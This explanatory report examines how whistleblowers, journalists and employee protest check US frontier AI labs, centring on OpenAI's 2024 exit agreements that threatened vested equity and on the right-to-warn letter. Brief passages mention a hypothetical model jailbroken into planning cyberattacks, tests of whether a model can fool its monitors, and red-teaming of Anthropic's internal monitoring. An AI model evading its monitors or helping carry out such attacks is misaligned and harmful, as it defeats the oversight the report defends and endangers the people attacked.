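# Whistleblowers, journalists and employee dissent as checks on US AI labs

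## How insiders and reporters can hold an AI company to account

Whistleblowers, journalists and dissenting employees act as informal checks on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, these companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Journalists check and publish what insiders tell them. Neither can order a company to do anything, but both can contribute to informal accountability, which is pressure through publicity, staff and reputation rather than regulators' orders or court judgments.

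Pressure from insiders and reporters matters more in AI than in aviation or medicine, because federal law places few binding safety duties on AI developers. The public learns how these companies behave mostly from what the companies choose to publish and what their staff reveal.

### What outsiders cannot see

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how serious the risks are. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

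Much of the hidden knowledge concerns models that a lab uses for its own work, sometimes long before release. Thousands of outsiders can test a model and find its faults once it is on sale, but they can't test one that only the company's staff can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to know, including how long the models work without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its own monitors. There is no standard procedure for reporting this information. Even specialists outside the labs lack insight into internal safeguards, so the discussion of them in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, is openly speculative.

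Governments could compel disclosure. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, list the usual tools: safety tests before release, third-party audits, registration and incident reports. They observed that the United States had mostly not made these mandatory. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One measure before the House would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits.

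California, New York and Illinois have gone further by enacting frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. California's law, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) claims that information about internal use leaves a company only when the company chooses. Given SB 53, that is slightly too strong, but it is close to right. As Charnock and colleagues point out, the law does not specify what information about internal deployments developers must disclose, and the company writes the summary.

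Labs also invite outsiders to test their systems. David Rein of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Invited testers are an alternative to whistleblowers, but the lab decides what they can access, while employees come across problems that nobody asked them to look for.

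### From a noticed danger to a changed company

Bullock and Arnold use a hypothetical to show what has to happen before inside knowledge makes a difference. A lab trains a model that beats its rivals. A routine safety test then shows that, with a bit of jailbreaking (prompting that gets a model past its safeguards), the model will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think users can easily bypass, and it publicly misrepresents the test results.

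An employee can change this outcome only if five things happen: the employee sees the problem, the employee tells someone, the recipient checks the account and spreads it, an audience with power over the company penalizes it, and the company changes what it does.

The chain can fail at the start because knowledge inside a large company is scattered. The engineer who ran a test and the person who drafted the public statement may never see each other's work. A company that fears leaks can make this worse by restricting access to results.

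An insider who does see the whole picture may still keep quiet. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) notes that misconduct is hard to observe from outside, and that people inside are torn between their values and their loyalty or fear retaliation. The fear has some basis. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers in many industries between 1978 and 2020 and found that at least 57% faced retaliation. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside. This is weak evidence that internal channels fail, because an employee whose manager promptly fixed the problem would rarely become a well-known whistleblower.

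Those who receive whistleblowers' reports also face limits. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024, and critics cited by Beri and Baker estimate that between 30 and 50 staff sift them. Reporters have fewer tips to read, but they have no power to demand documents and must judge technical claims from people who may be risking their jobs. Gathering many sources makes it harder for a company to dismiss a worry as one person's grudge. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it is widening dangerously fast. However, only test results could settle whether the models are in fact dangerous.

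Publication alone does a company little harm. The harm comes when people respond by withholding something the company needs or forcing it to act. Staff can quit, which hurts in a market where, according to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Meta offered several of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Customers can switch to a rival, investors can withhold money, legislators can pass laws, and courts can award damages. Any of these groups may also not react, and customers may even take a report that a model is alarmingly good at hacking as a sign that it is good at programming.

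In the last step, the company chooses its response, and it has a strong incentive to choose the easiest one that will quiet the audience. In the hypothetical, it could fix the safeguards, correct the misleading statement but release the model anyway, or focus on finding out who talked.

### Leaving, speaking and staying loyal

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the classic account of how people respond when an organisation goes wrong, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that they have two basic options: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means trying to change things by complaining or protesting. Exit signals that something is wrong, but voice gives the organisation more information because critics explain their reasons. In Hirschman's model, loyal members tend to stay and speak up.

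Four kinds of conduct by lab employees fit this scheme, with some overlap:

- **Whistleblowing** is voice directed at someone able to act, such as a board member or a regulator. The law protects only some of it.
- **Leaking** is the unauthorised disclosure of internal information, whatever the motive. An employee who sends a buried safety test to a newspaper is leaking and may well be whistleblowing too. One who passes on a product launch date is only leaking.
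- **Open dissent** is criticism under the employee's own name, for instance in a signed letter. It need not reveal any secret.
- **Resignation** is exit. A researcher who leaves quietly for another job tells the public nothing, while one who explains the decision combines exit with voice.

Hirschman worried that easy exit would weaken voice. In one of his examples, a public school declines, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people best able to say what went wrong. AI labs look exposed to the same problem. Their safety researchers have plenty of other job offers, and a lab that loses its most worried staff may have less internal dissent and become less careful.

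But exit can also prompt voice. Hirschman acknowledged this in 1993, after departures from East Germany in 1989 had led people who wanted to stay to protest in the streets. Something similar happened on a small scale at Anthropic in September 2026. A researcher resigned with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and key staff who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

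Loyalty is the part of Hirschman's theory that applies least well to the workplace. He had customers and members in mind, but a company can fire its employees. Managers may treat employees who complain as disloyal, so some may decide that loyalty means saying nothing.

### The contracts that raise the price of speaking

Four ordinary features of American technology jobs bear on whether an insider talks.

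A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids an employee to reveal confidential information. Companies have good reason to use NDAs, since a departing engineer could otherwise take trade secrets to a competitor. But a broadly worded NDA can cover test results showing that a model is dangerous, as well as training methods.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts. Someone who has signed one may not write that a lab's published safety plan is poor, though a nondisclosure agreement alone would not prevent this.

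Vested equity is a share in the company that an employee has already earned, usually by staying for a set period. It can make up much of a lab employee's wealth. Staff of a private company generally need its cooperation to sell their shares, so the company keeps leverage over them after they leave. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to accept sweeping non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign those terms.

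Employment in nearly every US state is at will by default, which means either side may end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. An employee fired after raising a concern must therefore show that a statute or contract prohibited the firing, and the statutes don't cover every warning about AI. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whistleblower protections are generally weaker for private-sector employees than for public ones, and private companies build most frontier models.

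Bullock and Arnold note that a company might well fail to enforce a broad nondisclosure agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit could still deter the whistleblower. An employee has to decide whether to speak before any judge rules on the agreement, and if sued would be paying for a lawyer in the meantime.

### Five levels of outcome

People who call a disclosure a success may mean anything from a front-page story to a new law. A five-step scale separates these outcomes. The examples continue the case of the lab that misrepresented its cyberattack test.

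| Level | What happens | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publicity | The concern becomes public | A newspaper reports that the lab misstated its test results |
| 2. Company response | The company answers with a denial, an apology or a promise | The chief executive apologises and promises a review |
| 3. Changed contract or policy | The company rewrites its terms or rules | The lab gives its safety team a veto over public statements about tests |
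| 4. Changed training, testing or release | The company treats a model differently | The lab withdraws the model until stronger safeguards pass a new test |
| 5. Binding duty | A public authority imposes a legal obligation | A legislature requires all labs to report such results to a regulator |

A case can skip levels, as when a legislature acts while the company says nothing. A higher level also does not always mean a safer model. The lab might reverse a level 4 change at the next release, and a level 5 duty that nobody enforces may achieve less than a level 3 policy that staff take seriously. The scale records how far events went after a disclosure, but it is harder to work out what caused them.

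### Suppression, coincidence and deterrence

The first difficulty is selection, because if a company silences an insider completely, nobody can study the case. Suppose that 100 employees at various labs each notice a serious danger. Sixty say nothing, 30 complain internally and get nowhere, and ten reach the press, after which five companies change course. An observer who counts news stories would see a success rate of five in ten, when the true rate is five in 100. Counting news stories can also hide successes. If managers had quietly fixed 20 of the 30 problems that staff raised internally, speaking up would have worked 25 times, but the observer would still have counted only five.

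Beri and Baker acknowledge this flaw in their own sample, which contains only whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. They write that it would ideally also include reports that had no effect and wrongdoing that nobody reported, but such cases often stay out of public view. They partly compensate by comparing each whistleblower's first report with their last, and by noting what they could learn about colleagues who kept silent.

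The second difficulty is that a change that follows a disclosure may have had another cause. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Shortly afterwards OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy that allows the board to overrule management on certain decisions. The crisis may have shaped the clauses on the board's powers, but OpenAI would very probably have published the policy anyway. It had announced in October that it was developing a policy of this kind, and Anthropic had published a comparable one in September.

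A change at an AI company is easier to credit to an insider's disclosure if the company had not already planned it, if it fixes the specific problem the insider exposed, and if rivals that had no such disclosure did not make the same change at about the same time. The company's own explanation deserves limited trust, since managers may not want to admit they gave in to pressure.

Deterrence is even harder to observe, because it can improve a lab's behavior without any insider speaking out. Suppose a lab would gain $50 million by hiding a bad test result and would lose $400 million if someone exposed it. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $40 million, so the lab comes out ahead on average by hiding the result. With a 20% chance, the expected loss is $80 million, so the lab is better off not hiding it.

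False accusations weaken this deterrent. A lab gains by hiding a result whenever G is greater than (p − q) × C, where G is the gain from hiding, C is the cost of exposure, p is the chance that a lab hiding something is exposed, and q is the chance that an honest lab suffers the same damage from a false report. If q rises to 10% in the second case, the expected penalty for hiding falls back to $40 million, so the lab hides the result after all. Beri and Baker make the same point about fines, arguing that firms have less reason to comply if they expect punishment whatever they do. Careful checking by reporters and regulators therefore helps preserve the deterrent, in addition to protecting the accused.

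It is unclear how much the fear of exposure changes AI companies' behavior. Charnock and colleagues cite 2005 research by Vinten and colleagues, which found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. A leak differs from an audit because it isn't scheduled. A company that fears one might improve its safety testing, or it might put less in writing. A year without disclosures from a lab could mean that there was nothing to disclose, that fear of exposure kept managers honest, or that contracts kept employees from speaking out. The best evidence would be internal messages in which managers weigh the chance of getting caught, but those tend to surface only through a lawsuit or another leak.

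## OpenAI's exit agreements and what their exposure changed

On May 17, 2024, Vox published Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), which first revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees who wanted to stay free to criticize the company risked losing vested equity likely worth millions of dollars. On May 22, Vox published Piper's second report, with key documents from hundreds of leaked pages. The next day, OpenAI began releasing former staff from the agreements.

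### How the papers worked together

OpenAI was a private company, and its employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, in units that were shares in the profits of a holding company. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a long contract that few employees had reason to study, set the rules for these units. By default, a quarter of a grant vested on the first anniversary and the rest vested monthly over the next three years, so someone who left after two years would have earned half of it.

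Under the same contract, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a "general release of claims". If they didn't, the company would cancel their units, including vested ones, and they would have to return any money it had paid on those units since they left.

In a general release, a person normally gives up the right to sue over past events. Someone who read the contract closely on joining could reasonably have expected to sign nothing worse. But the contract also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI used that clause to ask for promises about the future.

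The leaked papers that OpenAI (2024) prepared for people who resigned were a letter, which repeated the 60-day rule, and a release. In the release, the employee waived a long list of legal claims, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, to the extent the law allows. The employee also promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This promise had no end date, so Piper described it as lasting for life. OpenAI made no matching promise about the employee.

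Another clause required the employee to keep the terms secret "now and forever". The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax advisor, an accountant and immediate family, but would be liable if a relative then talked. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would breach it. Separate confidentiality terms covered the company's forecasts, policies, staffing and "philosophies", along with ordinary trade secrets.

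In return for a signature, OpenAI only let employees keep units they had already earned as part of their pay. In an ordinary severance deal, a company offers extra money for signing.

A former employee who signed could still lose the equity. If OpenAI later proved a breach, it could recover the equity and its legal costs. Disputes went to private arbitration, where the two sides split the arbitrator's fees and the loser generally paid the winner's lawyers. The release allowed reports to government agencies and preserved some rights under labor law. A former employee could therefore take a complaint to a federal regulator, but would have risked the equity by publishing it in a newspaper.

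The deadlines added pressure. The holding company's contract allowed 60 days, but the release lapsed if the employee did not sign it within seven. When one person asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another, who had asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer consulted by Vox, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

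Cancelling the units of people who didn't sign was only one of the powers that the contract gave OpenAI.

| Power | When the company could use it | Effect on the former employee |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | No acceptable release within 60 days | Vested units fall to zero |
| Removal | On listed grounds, such as a good-faith judgment that the person's continued membership would materially harm the company | The company may reduce the units to zero |
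| Forced purchase | At any time after departure | The person must give up the units for cash at "Fair Market Value" |
| Control of sales | Whenever the company organized a sale | The company chooses who may sell, how many units and at what price |

Vox described the removal power as covering any employee the company terminated. The text is somewhat narrower because it ties the loss of vested units to particular grounds for removal, but one of those grounds, harm to the company's interests, is loose enough that it could cover many cases.

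OpenAI's control over sales may have been its strongest power over employees. Nobody could transfer units without the company's consent, so employees depended on tender offers, occasional events at which approved buyers purchase shares in a private company. After one former employee refused to sign the first set of papers and hired a lawyer, OpenAI sent new papers that replaced the threat to cancel his units with a warning that he would be ineligible for future tender offers. He would still own the units but might have no way to sell them. He could not count on payouts either, because the holding company warned on the first page of its contract that it might never make a profit.

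### What Kokotajlo risked

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans). He refused to sign the exit agreement. In a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, he later valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. TIME put it at about $2 million. The equity had no public market price, so both figures are estimates.

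Even if he had thought there was only a 10% chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, his expected loss from refusing would still have been $170,000 before legal fees. In return he gained only the freedom to speak, which earned him no money. And $170,000 is too low a measure of the pressure, because for someone with nearly all their savings in one asset, a small chance of losing everything is worse than a certain loss of the same average size.

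A threat to cancel equity can work without anyone carrying it out. The company has to decide whether to cancel someone's equity only if that person refuses to sign or breaks the agreement, so if everyone gives in, it cancels nothing. OpenAI later said it had never taken back vested equity. Even if entirely accurate, that statement doesn't show whether the clause had no effect or worked perfectly, since no equity would be cancelled in either case. Vox reported that most former employees gave in.

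Kokotajlo's own case is a weak test of the assurance. He left in April, so his 60 days had not run out when Altman promised on May 18 to leave vested equity alone. He seems to have kept his units in the end, but he believed he was giving them up when he made the choice.

The secrecy clause shielded the agreements from scrutiny. Recruits could not learn from former employees what they would have to sign when they left, and outsiders could not tell whether former employees who stayed silent were content. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in the same week as Piper's first report. Leike's initial statement was just "I resigned", and people speculated about secret projects and boardroom revenge. He publicly criticized the company's safety culture a few days later, so his initial silence may have had nothing to do with a contract, but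 outsiders could not have known that when he resigned.

People can worry about their equity even when no one makes a threat. In July, Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who was "stressing" about what would happen to his locked-up vested equity, a "huge proportion" of his net worth.

### Six days from report to release

OpenAI did not comment before Piper's first story appeared. Afterwards, a spokesperson told her that the company had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her that this was a change in policy as they understood it. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

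On May 18 Altman apologized for the provision, said that OpenAI had never used it and promised to fix the paperwork. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

The documents that Vox published four days later made these accounts harder to believe. Altman had signed the holding company's contract, dated April 10, 2023, in all three places on its signature page. Kwon's signature was on the letter that told departing employees to sign a release "in order to retain such Units", and the release was in the name of the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the contract without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

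Altman's signature proves that he approved the contract, but he could have signed it without reading page 51, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have drafted. His claim of ignorance is therefore possible, but the same claim is much less plausible for the company as a whole. The letter with Kwon's signature stated the condition in one plain sentence, and staff were warning people about their equity by email that spring. The company also kept using the terms after Kwon's team noticed them, and was still issuing papers of this kind at the end of April.

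Leaked contracts are generally better evidence of what a company could do than of what its leaders intended, and they don't show whether a court would have enforced the terms. An employee could have argued that a promise to sign a "release of claims" did not commit them to lifelong silence, but an arbitrator might have disagreed. The emails show OpenAI using the clauses to pressure particular people, which the contracts alone could not establish.

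On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, and it removed those terms from its standard exit papers.

Vox had asked whether OpenAI would exclude people from tender offers, and a spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". The spokesperson did not say whether this applied to people who had refused to sign or had criticized the company. In June, after further press coverage, OpenAI told staff that current and former employees could take part in tender offers on equal terms. This concession was more useful than the promise not to cancel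 units, since units are worth little to people who can't sell them.

### How many people were free to speak

OpenAI told Vox that it was releasing former employees from their non-disparagement promises unless the promise was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI did not publish how many people it had released or how many were still bound.

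The exception might matter more than its size suggests. The standard release was one-sided, so anyone with a mutual agreement had probably negotiated it. Senior people were the most likely to have the lawyers and bargaining power to do that, and some of them may also know the most about how the company makes decisions. But a mutual agreement also benefits the former employee, and OpenAI could not cancel its own obligations without that person's consent. It could still have offered to end both sides' obligations.

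*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that appeared soon afterwards, said that the agreements had silenced hundreds of former employees and that few had publicly confirmed their release. Its title refers to a practice of some internet companies, which used to state on their websites that they had never received a secret government order for customer data. If an order arrived, they could delete the statement without breaking the order, and readers could infer that one had come. Former OpenAI staff could likewise state that they were under no secret agreement, and the absence of such a statement would suggest that a person might be bound by one.

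The lack of public confirmations is only weak evidence that OpenAI withheld the memo from many people. Those who received it may not have wanted to discuss a former employer, or may have feared damaging other relationships in a small industry. But OpenAI created the uncertainty by making the agreements secret, and it could have resolved most of it by publishing how many people it had released and how many remained bound.

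Some critics also doubted that the memo was legally binding, since it was a promise from one side and not a new contract. A court might well, however, hold a company to a written promise that people had relied on.

### Anthropic's non-disparagement terms

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024, an online accusation claimed that it had asked at least some employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish then acknowledged that the company had routinely put such terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since June 1. He said that people who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

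McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity. This is a large difference, because someone who turns down a severance payment loses money they did not yet have, while people leaving OpenAI stood to lose pay they had already earned. Both arrangements could still keep former employees from warning the public, whether they stayed silent in exchange for money or out of fear.

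The timing suggests that the reports about OpenAI also affected Anthropic. By McCandlish's account, the removal began nine days after OpenAI's memo. Anthropic's lawyers may have planned a review anyway, but there is no public sign of one before May.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 unnamed whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asking the agency to investigate OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements. The Washington Post obtained the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley and reported on it on July 13.

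The whistleblowers relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. It forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, and it expressly covers threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, barred disparagement with no exception for disclosures to the SEC, and had staff waive the rewards Congress created for successful tips.

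The leaked exit release only partly supports the complaint. It expressly let the employee give information to any federal agency, so on its face it did not block a report to the SEC. Its waiver of money is more troublesome. One clause waived any further recovery "from OpenAI" for taking part in an agency's investigation. A lawyer could argue that this did not cover the SEC's rewards, which come from its own fund. But another clause waived "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued claims on the employee's behalf, and a worried reader could easily take that to include a reward. The complaint also covered other agreements, which may have had worse terms.

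Two earlier cases suggest that the whistleblowers had a serious argument. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement used in its internal investigations, though the agency knew of no employee whom the statement had stopped from reporting. The rule can therefore apply to a threat that no one has carried out. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private company, $225,000 over separation agreements that let employees file complaints but made them waive whistleblower rewards. Penalties of that size would mean little to OpenAI, which was worth about $80 billion in 2024. An order to notify every former employee of their rights might have mattered more.

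OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential. No enforcement action over the agreements is publicly known, but that does not mean the SEC found them lawful.

The rule is also narrow. It protects a person who tells the SEC that a company may have misled investors, but not someone who tells a reporter that a model is dangerous. Much of what worries safety researchers has no clear connection to securities law.

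### Letters from Congress

On July 22 five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman about safety and the treatment of employees. They asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would commit to not enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements. Altman replied publicly on August 1 that in May the company had "voided" the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. He did not repeat the exception for mutual agreements, so it was unclear whether the company had dropped it.

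Grassley asked for the current agreements in a letter the same day, so that Congress could check the changes. A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI for details of its whistleblower protections and conflict-of-interest safeguards, citing the gap between the company's public statements and reports of its conduct. These letters got OpenAI to restate its promises in public, but they carried no penalty for an incomplete answer. A subpoena would have carried one, but no committee issued a subpoena over the agreements.

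In his reply to the senators, Altman also said that OpenAI was working with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, to give it early access to the company's next model. The two signed an agreement later that month. The leaked contracts probably did not lead to this, because Altman described talks that were already under way and Anthropic signed a similar agreement with the institute on the same day.

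### How far the exposure went

The case reached level 3 on the outcome scale because OpenAI changed its contracts and released most of the people who had signed them. The reports probably caused the change. The provision had survived for five years, and OpenAI dropped it within a week of the first story. The company's fixes also followed the coverage, with a promise about equity after the first report, a release from the non-disparagement terms after the second, and equal access to tender offers after the third round of stories. Kwon's claim that his team had already found the problem suggests that OpenAI might have softened the papers eventually. It does not explain why OpenAI released former employees, since an internal correction could have left them bound.

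The reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements had unusual advantages. A contract is short enough to publish, and readers don't need technical training to see what is wrong with taking back someone's pay. OpenAI could fix the problem with almost no effect on its products. Anger inside the company probably helped too, because current employees had their own equity at stake. A leaked safety test would have few of these advantages, and acting on it might mean delaying a model.

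The record contains no evidence that OpenAI trained, tested or released a model differently because of the leak, so the case does not reach level 4. The leak may have had an indirect effect by making it safer for former staff to speak. Kokotajlo and several other former employees signed the right-to-warn letter less than two weeks after the memo. The contracts cannot show how many warnings the agreements had suppressed before then, or whether any would have changed a decision about a model.

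The case did not reach level 5 either. No court or regulator is known to have ordered OpenAI to change its contracts, and its promises to former staff do not bind other labs. The AWPA, the federal bill Grassley introduced in May 2025, would prevent employees from signing away its protections.

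## Open letters, resignations and collective protest by lab staff

Under OpenAI's exit agreements, each departing employee had to decide alone whether to risk their equity. Employees who act together share the risk of retaliation and can threaten to stop a company's work, which no single person can do. Staff at AI companies have rarely used that threat, and in the most effective case they used it against the board that was supposed to oversee their company.

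### The right-to-warn letter

The group behind *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* formed after Daniel Kokotajlo wrote publicly about refusing OpenAI's exit terms, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers. The letter of June 4, 2024 had 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees. The other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Six signatories, all from OpenAI, withheld their names, and four of them still worked there. Nanda was the only current employee of either lab who signed by name.

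The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" cannot overcome them. Without effective government oversight, they wrote, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". The signatories thought whistleblower law helped little because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

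They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by holding up vested pay.
2. It will give current and former employees a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach its board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, including criticism in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
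4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

### The dispute over confidential information

The fourth principle requires the most of a company. Someone can say that a lab tests its models too little without revealing any secrets, but the fourth principle would also let that person publish the test results.

The signatories set two limits: employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and they should try an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, before going public. Until such a process exists, employees should stay free to warn the public directly. Companies therefore have a reason to build a good reporting channel, since it could reduce their risk of leaks.

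The letter's weakness is that it doesn't specify who judges whether a channel is adequate or has failed, so in practice the employee decides. Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected publicly that the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential material on their own judgment, and that such disclosures could be dangerous. For example, a report on how a model breaks into computer systems might help an attacker do the same.

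These objections are serious, but a flat ban on disclosure also has a serious drawback. A company can label any embarrassing test confidential, and in 2024 no federal regulator was responsible for acting on a warning about a legal but dangerous model. The independent organization in the second principle could have examined secret results without publishing them, which would have eased the conflict and made public disclosure a last resort.

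### Which principles the companies adopted

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The company pointed to its new Safety and Security Committee and its anonymous hotline. The hotline was not a concession to the signatories, since OpenAI (2026) dates it to April 2024. In a longer version of the statement, published by Android Authority (2024), OpenAI also promised to keep engaging with governments and civil society. It neither accepted nor rejected the four principles. Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Axios.

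In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2024) covered AI safety concerns only if they involved violations of law or company policy, which left out the lawful dangers the signatories had written about. The January 2026 version covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society (OpenAI, 2026).

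The letter may have helped bring about that change, but there are other possible causes. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes 13 recommendations that the nonprofit had made to the company, eight of which the new policy fully or partly met. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun the revision. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel, also took effect that month.

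OpenAI has mostly refused to let staff disclose confidential information. It lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct and still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets, citing national security, although it recognizes legally protected disclosures. But its appendix for the European Union accepts that the law may protect someone who goes to the media after reporting a concern and seeing no appropriate action in time, or who reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. That is close to the fourth principle, so OpenAI's EU staff may have a right that the company does not offer their American colleagues. The principle is therefore at least workable enough for OpenAI to operate under a version of it.

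Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 but described three internal reporting channels with confidentiality protections, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic has since published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments. AIWI noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy by late January 2026.

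| Principle | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contracts against risk-related criticism | Largely adopted in May 2024, before the letter | Largely adopted from June 2024 | No known public commitment |
| Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly: an anonymous line to compliance staff, who may inform a board committee; free access to authorities | Partly: internal channels with confidentiality protections | No published policy by January 2026 |
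| Support for public criticism | Some staff criticize openly; the policy protects internal debate and reports to authorities | Some staff criticize openly; no known general promise | Some staff criticize openly; no known general promise |
| No retaliation for disclosing secrets as a last resort | Refused, except where the law protects it | No known public commitment | No known public commitment |

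Companies have most fully adopted the principle on contracts, but OpenAI had conceded this point before the letter appeared. The letter clearly drew a company response, which is level 2 on the outcome scale. It plausibly also contributed to the later policies, which is level 3, but only in a small way.

### Google staff and Project Maven

Larger groups of employees have won more. In 2018 Google employees discovered that their company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". More than 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen employees resigned.

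In June, two months after the letter became public, Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. It then published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. The staff probably deserve most of the credit, because Google executives had hoped Maven would lead to larger military contracts and had no evident commercial reason to drop it.

This was a limited level 3 outcome. The contract was tiny next to Google's revenue, so giving it up cost the company little. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles, less than seven years after making it.

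### The staff revolt that brought back Altman

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, it said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. Within three days, most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed.

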